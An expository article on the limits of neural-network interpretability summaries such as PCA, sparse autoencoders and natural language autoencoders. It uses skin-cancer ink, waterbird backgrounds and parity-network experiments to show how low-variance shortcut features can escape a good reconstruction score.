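# What lossy summaries of neural network internals leave out

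## Summaries of a network's internals and the part they do not explain

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list at one layer for one input is an *activation*. A language model computes one activation per layer for every token, which is a word or part of a word. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes activations as the numbers between the input words and the output words.

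Activations matter because two networks can score equally well on a test for different reasons, and those reasons determine how each behaves on new inputs. But an activation can contain thousands of unlabeled numbers, so researchers compress it into a *summary* that a person can understand, such as a few coordinates, a list of features, or a paragraph of English. A summary almost always loses information. The lost information may include the cue a network relies on, especially when that cue is dull, such as a background or a smudge at the edge of the picture.

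### Ink in skin images

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before cutting it out, so the ink appears in medical photographs. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) measured the ink's effect on a skin-cancer classifier that was trained on more than 120,000 images and approved in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles, 107 benign and 23 cancerous (melanomas), with and without ink. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the benign moles as melanoma on clean skin and 58 on inked skin, so its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. When the researchers cropped out the ink, the false alarms dropped to 3. That is fewer than on clean, uncropped skin, so something besides the ink may also have misled the network, though cropping also changes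 how the mole is framed. The researchers guess that ink appeared mostly on melanomas in the training images.

Ink is a *shortcut feature* here, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, so a model that relies on it fails when the correlation breaks. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more exact definition, which requires someone to first specify which input features are relevant to the task. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, and a shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, and some come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer signed all the waterbird pictures. Ink is hard to classify because doctors also mark suspicious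 moles in real clinics.

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. If the task were to recognise habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the shortcut. Inspecting a network's internals can therefore show which features the network uses, but cannot by itself show which of them are shortcuts.

Shortcuts can also make a classifier miss a cancer. In one public collection of skin images, coloured calibration patches tend to appear next to benign moles. *S²COPE* (2026) reports that a classifier got 74.9% of malignant lesions wrong when such a patch was inserted into the pictures, though it had classified all of them correctly before. Retraining the classifier on data with many of the patch images filtered out only reduced this to 59.9%.

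### The summaries in use

Suppose an auditor has a classifier like the one that reacts to ink, but does not yet know that it does. Whether the auditor finds out depends on the kind of summary they use.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The summary is the activation's position along the top few directions. This discards the other directions, and with them any feature that doesn't move activations far.

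A layer of $m$ numbers has at most $m$ principal components, yet a network may represent more than $m$ properties by letting their directions overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) addresses this with a much larger dictionary of directions, of which it uses only a few at a time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

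where $h$ is the activation and $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt version. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, $z$ holds the strength of each one (mostly zeros), $\sigma$ is a function that silences weak entries, and $U$, $b$ and $c$ are further learned numbers. One dictionary entry, with its strength, is a *latent*. Training favours a small rebuilding error and few active latents, and it gives no latent a meaning. An SAE might devote a latent to ink, spread ink over several latents, or leave it in the error that even very large dictionaries fail to remove.

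People, or language models standing in for them, usually label a latent by looking at its *top-activating examples*, the inputs on which it is strongest. The label then needs checking, which *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) does with a prompt containing a proposed explanation and a set of text snippets, each with its strongest token and active stretches marked. The response to the prompt is a yes or no for every snippet. Top-activating examples are also a summary, and they leave out all the inputs on which the latent is only weakly active. They can also make a wrong label look right. If a latent responds to ink and its ten strongest pictures are all inked melanomas, the label "melanoma" fits every one of them.

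With a *named concept set*, researchers list the properties they can think of and measure how much of the activations each accounts for. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) splits a layer's variance into a share for each concept, a share for the label the network is supposed to predict, and an *unexplained share* that belongs to none of them. Its list for skin images has nine artefacts, including band-aids. A large unexplained share may mean that the list lacks a shortcut, or that the network stores the listed concepts in a form too nonlinear for the method to detect. But a shortcut missing from the list, such as ink, correlates with the label, so part of its variance can be counted in the label's share instead and mistaken for legitimate diagnosis.

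All of these describe one layer at a time. A *circuit diagram* traces how features at one layer affect features at later layers and finally the output. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one by replacing some of a language model's components with sparser, more readable ones that imitate them. The imitation is imperfect, so the diagram keeps the leftover at each layer and token as an *error node*, which affects the output but has no label. With its error nodes included, the diagram reproduces the original network exactly on the given prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it does not measure how much of the computation anyone has understood.

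The newest kind of summary is plain text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) for language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A verbalizer turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a reconstructor turns that text alone back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation closely matches the original. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, English takes the place of the SAE's code, so there is no dictionary to label afterwards. However, the training objective doesn't require the text to be true, and NLAs do invent details.

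An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA text suggested that the model was treating faint, spurious cues as signs of the user's native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

### Measuring what is left over

PCA, SAEs and NLAs all yield a *reconstruction* $\hat{h}$, the activation as rebuilt from the summary alone. The *residual* is the difference, $e = h - \hat{h}$. (The "residual stream" of a transformer, the design behind most language models, is something else: the running total that its layers add to.) The usual measure of the residual's size is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), and its complement is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

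$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \text{FVU}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations, $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation, and the double bars denote a vector's length. A summary that always returned the mean would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1.

If three activations of two numbers each have mean $(0, 0)$ and vary most along the first coordinate, a PCA summary with one component keeps that coordinate and drops the other.

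| Activation $h$ | Reconstruction $\hat{h}$ | Residual $e$ | $\|h - \bar{h}\|^2$ | $\|e\|^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1)$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 5 | 1 |
| $(2, -1)$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(0, -1)$ | 5 | 1 |
| $(-4, 0)$ | $(-4, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | 16 | 0 |
| Total | | | 26 | 2 |

The FVU is $2/26$, or about 0.08, and the FVE is about 0.92. Despite the high FVE, the top two activations now have the same reconstruction. If the second coordinate recorded ink, nobody could tell the inked picture from the clean one from their reconstructions.

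The formula requires a reconstruction, so it does not apply to a set of top-activating examples or a label alone. Researchers also call several different leftovers "dark matter": the FVU, the share of a circuit diagram's paths that run through error nodes, and the share of prompts for which a diagram gave no satisfying explanation. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers, since each is a fraction of something different.

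Neither FVE nor FVU shows what the residual contains or whether it matters, so researchers use two other tools to find out. One is a *probe*, a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read one property, such as the presence of ink, from activations. A successful probe shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it, since probes can read many properties even from networks with random weights.

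A *splice test* runs the network with $\hat{h}$ in place of $h$ and measures how much the output changes. A large change means that the residual contained something the network needed on those inputs, but the test does not show what it was.

### Two senses of "faint"

The claim that summaries lose faint signals can mean two different things, and evidence for one does not carry over to the other.

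A *low-variance signal* accounts for little of the variance in the activations, however much it affects the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute an easy property of its input and a hard one, and got both right on new data. At the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for more than half the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Methods such as PCA that use variance to judge importance will tend to miss the hard property.

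An *inconspicuous signal* is one that a person or a describing model tends not to mention, regardless of its variance. In the user study *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants labeled the concepts in an AI system's explanations. For most types of concept, they regularly named relations between the things shown and mentioned surface features in fewer than 1% of trials. For concepts the study classed as irrelevant, they named relations less often and surface features more often. An ink detector may be closer to these irrelevant concepts, so the study is only weak evidence of how people would label one.

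Part of an image can change a network's activation a lot even if people don't mention it when they say what the image shows. For example, a beach may fill most of a photograph and strongly affect the activation, while everyone who sees the photograph says "gull". A large residual therefore isn't evidence that backgrounds and textures are in it.

According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, networks tend to adopt a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the relevant features. Lampinen and colleagues report that easy, early-learned features take up more of the variance. Together, these findings give some reason to expect many shortcuts to be among the top components and, if they are lost, to be lost when somebody labels those components. This won't hold for every shortcut, but anyone who uses reconstruction error to argue that a summary leaves out backgrounds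 has to show that those backgrounds are low-variance at the layer being summarized.

### Why a signal may be missing

A summary may omit information because the activation never held it, which is called a *storage gap*. The information may sit at another layer or token, or the network may not have computed it at all. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) worked with models that had learned to keep a secret word. For several of these words, their natural language autoencoder (NLA) surfaced the word better from an early layer than from the later layer it had trained on. They also tried to tell from NLA text whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Neither a better NLA nor training beyond the early stages helped, and they suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done without the hint.

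A *readout gap* occurs when an activation holds information that the summary fails to convey. For example, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares a probe with a verbalizer that found the same share of the true content. About 80% of what the probe reported was correct, against 44% to 63% for the verbalizer's text. Bazzani and Mossing suggest two possible causes in an NLA. Mentioning the information may do little to improve reconstruction, or training may reward mentioning it but the NLA has not yet learned to do so.

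The summary may also have contained the signal, and the reader missed it. A person who looks at ten inked melanomas and writes "melanoma" has missed the ink. A careful reader of NLA text might make the same mistake. Because NLAs invent details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across tokens. This is sensible advice, but readers who follow it will tend to discard a true cue that appears at only one token along with the invented details.

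Probes help to tell these cases apart. If a probe detects ink in $h$ but not in $\hat{h}$, the summary dropped it. If it detects ink in both, the problem is probably in the labelling or the reading. A probe that fails on $h$ is weaker evidence, because the network may store the ink in a form a linear classifier cannot detect.

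## Why a good reconstruction score can hide a signal the network uses

PCA, SAEs and NLAs are all optimized for low squared reconstruction error. That error weights every direction of the activation equally, but later layers may respond far more strongly to some directions than to others. A summary can therefore score well and still lose a signal that determines the output.

### A background with 1% of the variance

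Suppose a network sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, and one of its layers has only two numbers. The first is $3s$, where $s$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird. The second is $0.3b$, where $b$ is $+1$ for a watery background and $-1$ for dry land. All four combinations are equally common. The output gives the two numbers weights of 1 and 10, and a positive output means "waterbird":

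$$y = 1\cdot(3s) + 10\cdot(0.3b) = 3s + 3b$$

In the activation, the bird signal has a variance of 9 and the background signal has a variance of 0.09, so the background holds $0.09/9.09$, or about 1%, of the total. A one-component PCA summary keeps the bird signal and drops the background, so its fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 99%. But in the output each signal has a variance of 9, so the background accounts for half of the total.

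| Picture | Activation | True output | Reconstruction | Output from reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | $(3, 0.3)$ | 6 | $(3, 0)$ | 3 |
| Waterbird on land | $(3, -0.3)$ | 0 | $(3, 0)$ | 3 |
| Landbird on water | $(-3, 0.3)$ | 0 | $(-3, 0)$ | −3 |
| Landbird on land | $(-3, -0.3)$ | −6 | $(-3, 0)$ | −3 |

The network cannot identify a waterbird on land, but an auditor who saw only the reconstructions would think that it recognises waterbirds anywhere.

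When the directions vary independently, as here, each one contributes its variance times the square of its output weight to the variance of a linear output. FVE includes only the direction's variance. A small residual $e$ does limit the squared output error $(w \cdot e)^2$, which can't exceed $\|w\|^2\|e\|^2$, where $w$ is the list of output weights. But here $\|w\|^2$ is 101, so a residual of squared length 0.09 could cause a squared output error of up to 9.09, and the actual squared error is 9.

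One dominant direction can also make the score look good when the summary reproduces everything else badly. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the total FVU is a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

When the summary reproduces the first direction almost perfectly, the FVU of the rest is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported figure. In the bird example that factor is 101, which turns a reported 1% into about 100%. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, derived this formula and found a factor of about 890 in a middle layer of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Their SAEs for that layer explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. A few enormous values cause this imbalance, and in some models they occur mainly at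 the first token. Leaving that token out cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen the share stayed at 99.7%.

The network may not use that missing 33%. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, tested how closely the variance along a direction matches how much the model uses it. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions hold 90% of the variance, but removing the variation along them did not worsen the model's predictions on the passage shown. Keeping only the top 32 components, which hold 99% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity (its error at predicting text, where lower is better) from 29 to 269. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models Quemy tested, however, variance is spread more evenly, and choosing directions by variance worked about as well as choosing them by their effect on the output. The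 bird example therefore describes some layers of some models, and its numbers may not hold for any particular one.

Experiments of this kind can measure either of the two factors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* split Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal vectors for concepts into two parts. One part, built from directions that make the model likely to say particular words, held only 6–7% of a vector's variance. When that part was swapped for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. But the researchers rescaled both changes to the same size. In the bird example, an equal-sized test would reveal the weights of 1 and 10, but not that the bird and the background each contribute 3.

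### What a sparsity penalty drops

An SAE also has to keep its list of active latents short. Suppose a feature is either absent or present with strength $a$, along a direction at right angles to every other feature, and the training loss is the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent. When the feature is present, leaving it out adds $a^2$ to the loss and coding it exactly adds $\lambda$. It is worth coding only if

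$$a^2 > \lambda$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a bird of strength 3 easily passes ($a^2 = 9$), and a background of strength 0.3 just fails ($a^2 = 0.09$). The output weight of 10 doesn't affect the comparison.

Other designs change the threshold for keeping a feature, but still ignore how much the feature affects the network's output. Some SAEs add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the latent's strength $z$. For a feature of strength $a$, minimising $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, so weak features vanish and strong ones are reconstructed slightly too weakly. A TopK SAE has no such penalty but keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each input, so it might keep a faint background in a plain picture and drop it in a crowded one.

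The dictionary has limited space too. An entry for a feature that is present on a fraction $p$ of inputs lowers the average loss by about

$$p\,(a^2 - \lambda)$$

so the best dictionary of $N$ entries holds the $N$ features with the largest gains. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out the case where every feature has strength 1, in which the dictionary fills up in order of frequency. When strengths differ, a common weak feature can beat a rare strong one. With $\lambda = 0.05$, a background of strength 0.3 that appears in half of all pictures gains 0.02, and an object of strength 3 that appears in one picture in a thousand gains only 0.009. If the background were that rare as well, its gain would be 0.00004.

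By this argument, a shortcut cue that appears in half of the pictures has a good chance of getting a dictionary entry if it is above the strength threshold. A cue that appears in only a few pictures, such as a calibration patch or a photographer's signature, is much more likely to be lost.

The formula assumes that features don't overlap and that each latent serves one feature, and neither holds exactly in real networks. A feature with several dimensions, such as position around a circle, can also use latents that would otherwise go to rarer features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and some of the shapes they tried didn't cause the problem. But latents were wasted in at least one real SAE, described by Shi and colleagues. It used 593 latents for the highest-variance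 direction at one site, where changing that direction had no effect after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used only two latents for that direction.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction about frequency on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, a few common and most rare. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features each one recovered were mostly the common ones. When the researchers made all the features equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them but the other three still recovered almost none, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

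Some of those failures may come from the encoder itself. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each SAE design can detect only features of a certain shape. A standard SAE needs a flat boundary between inputs with the feature and inputs without it, so it can miss even a strong and common feature if the boundary is curved.

### When the background always comes with the object

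The example so far has treated bird and background as independent, but a shortcut exists because they are correlated. Suppose every waterbird in the data used to fit the summary is on water and every landbird is on land. All the activations then lie along the direction $(3, 0.3)$, and a one-component summary reproduces them perfectly, including the background's contribution.

The summary fails when a waterbird stands on land. Such a bird's activation is $(3, -0.3)$, and the reconstruction is about $(2.94, 0.29)$. The residual accounts for only 4% of the activation's squared length, but the reconstruction now represents the background as water instead of land. The output computed from it is 5.9, when the true output is 0. An error like this would hardly affect the FVE over ordinary data, because the summary fails only on the rare pictures that would expose the shortcut.

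An SAE has the same difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. The SAE will likely learn a single latent for "waterbird on water", which a person would probably label "waterbird".

### Other filters

PCA can miss a feature because of the contexts in which it occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that much of the information of interest depends on context, so variance over a whole dataset doesn't capture it.

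Showing only the inputs that activate a latent most strongly leaves out the contrasts a reader needs. A latent that points along $(3, 0.3)$ has a strength of 3.01 on waterbirds over water and 2.96 on waterbirds over land, so its ten strongest pictures will all show water. The pictures over land, which would show that the latent is almost as strong without water, are further down the list.

Circuit diagrams rank contributions by their effect on the output, which variance ignores. In the bird example, the background contributes as much as the bird, so it would stay in the diagram. But diagrams leave out contributions below a cutoff, which can remove an effect spread over many latents. If a texture works through 30 latents that each add 0.1 to the output, together they add 3, but a cutoff of 0.5 removes them all. The rankings can also be unreliable. For each of five language models, Delisle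 and Tan listed the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most, and between 43 and 48 of them had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start.

An NLA's text has a length limit and is scored by squared error on activations rescaled to unit length. A phrase about the bird's background could therefore improve the score by about 1% at most, and the same number of words might improve it more by describing something else. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* shows how quickly training removes words that don't help. The researchers capped the text at 150 tokens and started from examples that all ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed that sentence in under 100 steps. But the sentence carried no information because it was the same every time, so the test doesn't show what happens to a faint but real cue. The starting examples may matter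 too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with Claude's summaries of the passages, and a cue that a summariser would skip is probably at a disadvantage from the start.

A list of only the signals that researchers can readily label can leave out even the largest ones. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied a task in which a language model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. At the position where the model answers, the SAE's full set of latents explained 99.7% of the variance, while the fifteen latents that the researchers had identified as carrying name information explained 30.7%. The rest of the variance might reflect grammar, or more information about names in a form that nobody recognised.

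| Summary | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Directions that vary most in the chosen data | Low-variance directions, however strongly later layers respond to them |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features strong enough to cover the penalty and common enough for a dictionary entry | Weak or rare features, and the difference between features that always occur together |
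| Top-activating examples | The inputs on which a latent is strongest | Weaker responses, including the contrasts that would correct a wrong label |
| Named concept set | Concepts that somebody listed | Anything unlisted, whatever its variance |
| Circuit diagram | Contributions above a cutoff on one prompt | Small contributions that add up, and the content of the error nodes |
| Text description | Phrases that improve reconstruction most for their length | Low-variance details, and details that take many words |

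### The case for expecting shortcuts in the summary

The same theory also supports the opposite prediction, that most summaries should catch most shortcuts. Shortcuts tend to be easy to learn, and features that are easy and learned early take up more of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues found that features more common in the data also take up more of the variance, and a cue has to be fairly common in the training data to be worth relying on. A shortcut should therefore have high variance and be likely to get a dictionary entry, while a summary is most likely to miss legitimate features that are hard to learn.

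In the bird example, this means swapping the two strengths with each other, and likewise the two weights, so that the background has strength 3 and the bird has strength 0.3. PCA now keeps the background and drops the bird. An auditor would spot the shortcut at once but might wrongly conclude that the network ignores birds.

I'd expect this to be right about many shortcuts, but it has a gap.

A feature's variance depends on the data used to fit the summary, which may differ from the data the network learned its shortcut from. A feature of strength $a$ present on a fraction $p$ of inputs has variance $p(1-p)a^2$. If ink appears on half of the training pictures but on 1% of the pictures used to fit the summary, its variance is about 25 times smaller in the second set, though the network relies on it just as much.

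*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the direction that a probe uses to tell true statements from false ones. At the same layer of a language model, that direction accounted for 0.5% to 29% of the variance, depending on which of nine tasks supplied the inputs. A summary that ranks directions by variance could therefore place it near the top when fitted to one task and lose it when fitted to another.

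### Telling the two predictions apart

The cleanest test starts with a shortcut that researchers planted themselves. If they tested only shortcuts they had found with PCA or an SAE, the results would automatically support the opposite prediction, because those tools had already captured the shortcuts. Lampinen and colleagues make a similar point about causal experiments, which usually target features already identified by tools such as PCA or clustering.

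Researchers can plant a shortcut and compare its share of the layer's variance with the relevant feature's share. If shortcuts are well represented in summaries, the planted one should have the larger share and appear among the first few components or in a small dictionary. If summaries tend to omit shortcuts, it should appear only in a very large summary. If the shortcut has high variance because it is easy to learn and learned early, making it harder to learn or introducing it later in training should shrink its share.

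Probes provide a second test, using pictures in which the shortcut and the object vary independently. If the summaries omit the shortcut, a probe should detect it much less accurately from $\hat{h}$ than from $h$. Similar scores support the prediction that the summaries keep the shortcut, though a probe can succeed even when the summary has made the signal much weaker.

A splice test can show whether enough of the signal survives to matter. In the bird example, the true network gives a waterbird on land an output of 0, and the network running on the reconstruction gives it 3, the correct answer. Splicing in a summary that drops a shortcut should improve the network on pictures where the correlation breaks, while splicing in one that keeps the shortcut should leave the same mistakes in place. A general improvement or decline on all pictures would be little evidence either way, so the comparison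 has to include pictures where the correlation holds.

### Encrypted computation

Both predictions assume that the features a network uses leave some visible pattern in its activations. Lampinen and colleagues show that a system can compute without such a pattern. Their example is *homomorphic encryption*, a way to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step takes in encrypted values and produces a new one, which anyone with the key can decrypt to get the correct intermediate result.

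If a network worked like this, a summary could reproduce its activations perfectly and still reveal nothing about what the network was computing. Linear probes would also miss the information, even though it was there. So an auditor can't be sure from the activation patterns alone that they have found every feature the network uses.

Ordinary trained networks are very different from encryption schemes, which people design to defeat decoding, because nothing in normal training rewards that. Homomorphic encryption is also too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints push learned systems towards simpler formats. They note that different systems often arrive at similar representations, which would be surprising if each used its own code. But they also offer another possible explanation, that the systems agree mainly on the easiest features,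 which dominate the comparison.

An ordinary classifier's output also has to be unencrypted. Its last step is usually a weighted sum, so whatever decides the answer must be available in linear form at the final layer, and an auditor with access to the network can inspect the weights that do any earlier decoding. Full encryption is therefore implausible, but some shortcuts may still be hard to find. By the final layer, the network may have merged ink and the mole's shape into a single melanoma score, and at earlier layers the ink may be in a form that no linear method can read.

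## Experiments on networks whose features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features inside a large trained network, so researchers cannot check a summary of the network against one. They can make this check if they choose the features themselves, either by training a small network on a task that requires those features or by generating artificial activations from them. They then see how many of the features a summary recovers.

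### One bit and the parity of four

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on lists of zeros and ones. One of its outputs had to report a single input bit, and the other had to report whether the sum of four different bits was odd:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

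The other inputs were noise. Parity is hard to learn because flipping any one of the four bits flips the answer, so knowing three of them doesn't help predict it. The researchers copied the easy bit to four inputs so that both features depended on the same number of inputs, but this made little difference. By the end of training, the network got both features right every time on new data. The features were independent and each determined one yes-or-no output, so neither mattered more to the task.

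The researchers then used the value of one feature alone to predict the activation at the layer just before the outputs. The FVE of this prediction was, as already mentioned, over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues point out in their 2025 follow-up that a network with two outputs can use at most two directions of this layer, so the variance in every other direction has no effect on its answers. A summary could therefore reproduce much of the layer's variance and still lose everything the hard output depends on.

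The top two principal components leave out the hard feature. A plot of them shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy bit, with odd and even cases mixed together in both. Anyone who saw only this plot would think the network computed just the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. Training the network on additional easy features moved the hard one to lower-ranked components.

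To check that the network used these weak signals, the researchers computed a difference vector for each feature, the predicted activations with the feature minus those without it, and shifted the activations by positive or negative multiples of that vector. Shifts along the easy feature's vector flipped every easy answer and no hard ones. Shifts along the hard feature's vector flipped every hard answer, and changed easy answers only when the shift was extremely large. The hard answers also flipped after much smaller shifts, which follows from the variances. A feature that is present half the time, with a difference vector of length $d$, contributes a variance of $d^2/4$, so a tenfold gap in variance means the vectors differ in length by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

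### What gives a feature a large share

Networks learn the easy feature first, which might by itself explain why it accounts for more of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training a network on the hard feature until the network had mastered it, and only then adding the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance.

The rest of the gap has to do with how networks compute parity. Different methods leave different intermediate results in the activations, and the prediction doesn't include these because it uses only the final answer. The researchers therefore measured the variance explained by all 16 patterns of the four bits. A large gap remained when the network was trained on both features simultaneously, but it disappeared when the hard feature was trained first, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance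 than the easy one. So some of the variance that seemed to be missing was present in a form that nobody would have measured without knowing which four bits to look at.

In one test, one feature was present in half of the training examples and another of equal difficulty was present in a tenth of them. The network computed both perfectly, but the more common feature took up more variance.

The same researchers trained transformers and image networks to output several features at once. The usual pattern held in many of these tests, but it depended on the layer and the design.

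| Network and task | Layer | Larger share | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, letter sequences | Just before the output | Exact match to a string | Parity of the matches |
| Transformer, nested brackets | End of the encoder (the part that reads the input) | Maximum nesting depth | Type of the first bracket |
| Transformer, nested brackets | Just before the output | Type of the first bracket | Features that depend on nesting |
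| Plain convolutional network, one object | Final pooling layer | Colour | Shape |
| ResNet, one object | Final pooling layer | Shape | Colour |
| Both image networks, three objects | Final pooling layer | Properties of one object | Whether two objects match |

Independently of difficulty, features in the transformers took up more variance if the model had to report them earlier in its output or if they had more possible answers. For example, the identity of a noun took up more variance than whether it was singular or plural.

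The clearest exception is the ResNet, an image network whose layers add their results to their input instead of replacing it. Colour was still the easiest feature for it to learn and shape the slowest, yet shape dominated its activations. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the additive connections may favour features that combine information from a large area, but adding similar connections to the small parity network didn't shift its bias. When the picture contained three objects, ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape. In another exception, the parity network developed a slight bias towards the hard feature when trained with the common optimizer Adam and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), but only after very long training.

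### The easy feature as the likelier shortcut

These experiments show that a network can rely on a feature that a variance-based summary leaves out. But that feature was parity, which was complex and a legitimate part of the task. A shortcut is usually more like the single bit, which PCA put in the first component.

To compare with shortcuts more directly, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of their finished networks, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. They then tested the classifiers on data where only one of the features predicted the label. The classifiers relied on both features about equally when both had been weak predictors, but much more on the easy one when both had been strong. A later classifier was thus more likely to adopt the feature with the larger share of the variance as a shortcut, which supports the prediction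 that summaries should catch most shortcuts.

The exceptions limit how widely this conclusion applies. Colour can easily be a shortcut in an image task, but in the single-object ResNets it accounted for less variance than shape, so a summary that ranked directions by variance would have dropped colour first. Such a summary is also more likely to drop a rare cue, however simple the cue is. And because each feature had its own output, none of the networks had a reason to use one feature in place of another. In a network with a real shortcut, the shortcut and the relevant feature can both be used to predict the same label, and their shares of the variance might be different.

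### Networks that look alike

The same imbalance misleads researchers who compare networks. In *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), they measure the distance between one network's activations for each pair of inputs, do the same for a second network, and correlate the two sets of distances. Neuroscientists use RSA to compare artificial networks with brains.

In the 2025 follow-up, a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. The networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look much like each other either, although they had learned the same task. When each network was trained on several features, networks trained on hard features looked more like networks trained on easy ones than like each other. An auditor who used RSA to check whether two classifiers work in the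 same way could wrongly conclude either that they do or that they don't.

Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better similarity measure would solve this. Cosine distance, which is less directly tied to variance, gave similar results in the 2024 experiments, and a measure that ignored variance altogether would give equal weight to the many directions that are only noise. They also see a problem with causal tests, because a strong push along one feature can overwhelm the contribution of another, so that the first appears to be the only one the network uses. They suggest listing everything the network can do and checking whether the features found so far account for all of it. Nobody can write the full list for a large model, but in the parity network this check would quickly expose the omission, since nothing in the top two components explains the second output.

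### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

A summary that omits a feature required by only some inputs should work well except on those inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this with a kind of splice test. They replaced part of a transformer's computation with a simplified version and compared the modified model's predictions with the original's.

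The experiments used two-layer transformers trained to continue strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. It does this through *attention*, in which each token has a vector called a query and the tokens it can draw on have vectors called keys. The better a key matches the query, the more information the token takes from that key's position. The models closed brackets correctly every time on strings with structures seen in training, almost every time on new structures, and about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

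The researchers simplified the second layer's queries and keys in two ways, fitting each on 1,000 training strings. One method kept only the directions along which the vectors were largest, much as PCA does. The other replaced each vector with the nearest of a fixed set of cluster centres. On familiar structures, the simplified model nearly always made the same prediction as the original, even with as few as four dimensions. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Even with eight dimensions, it did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost the finer distinctions that the model needed for new structures.

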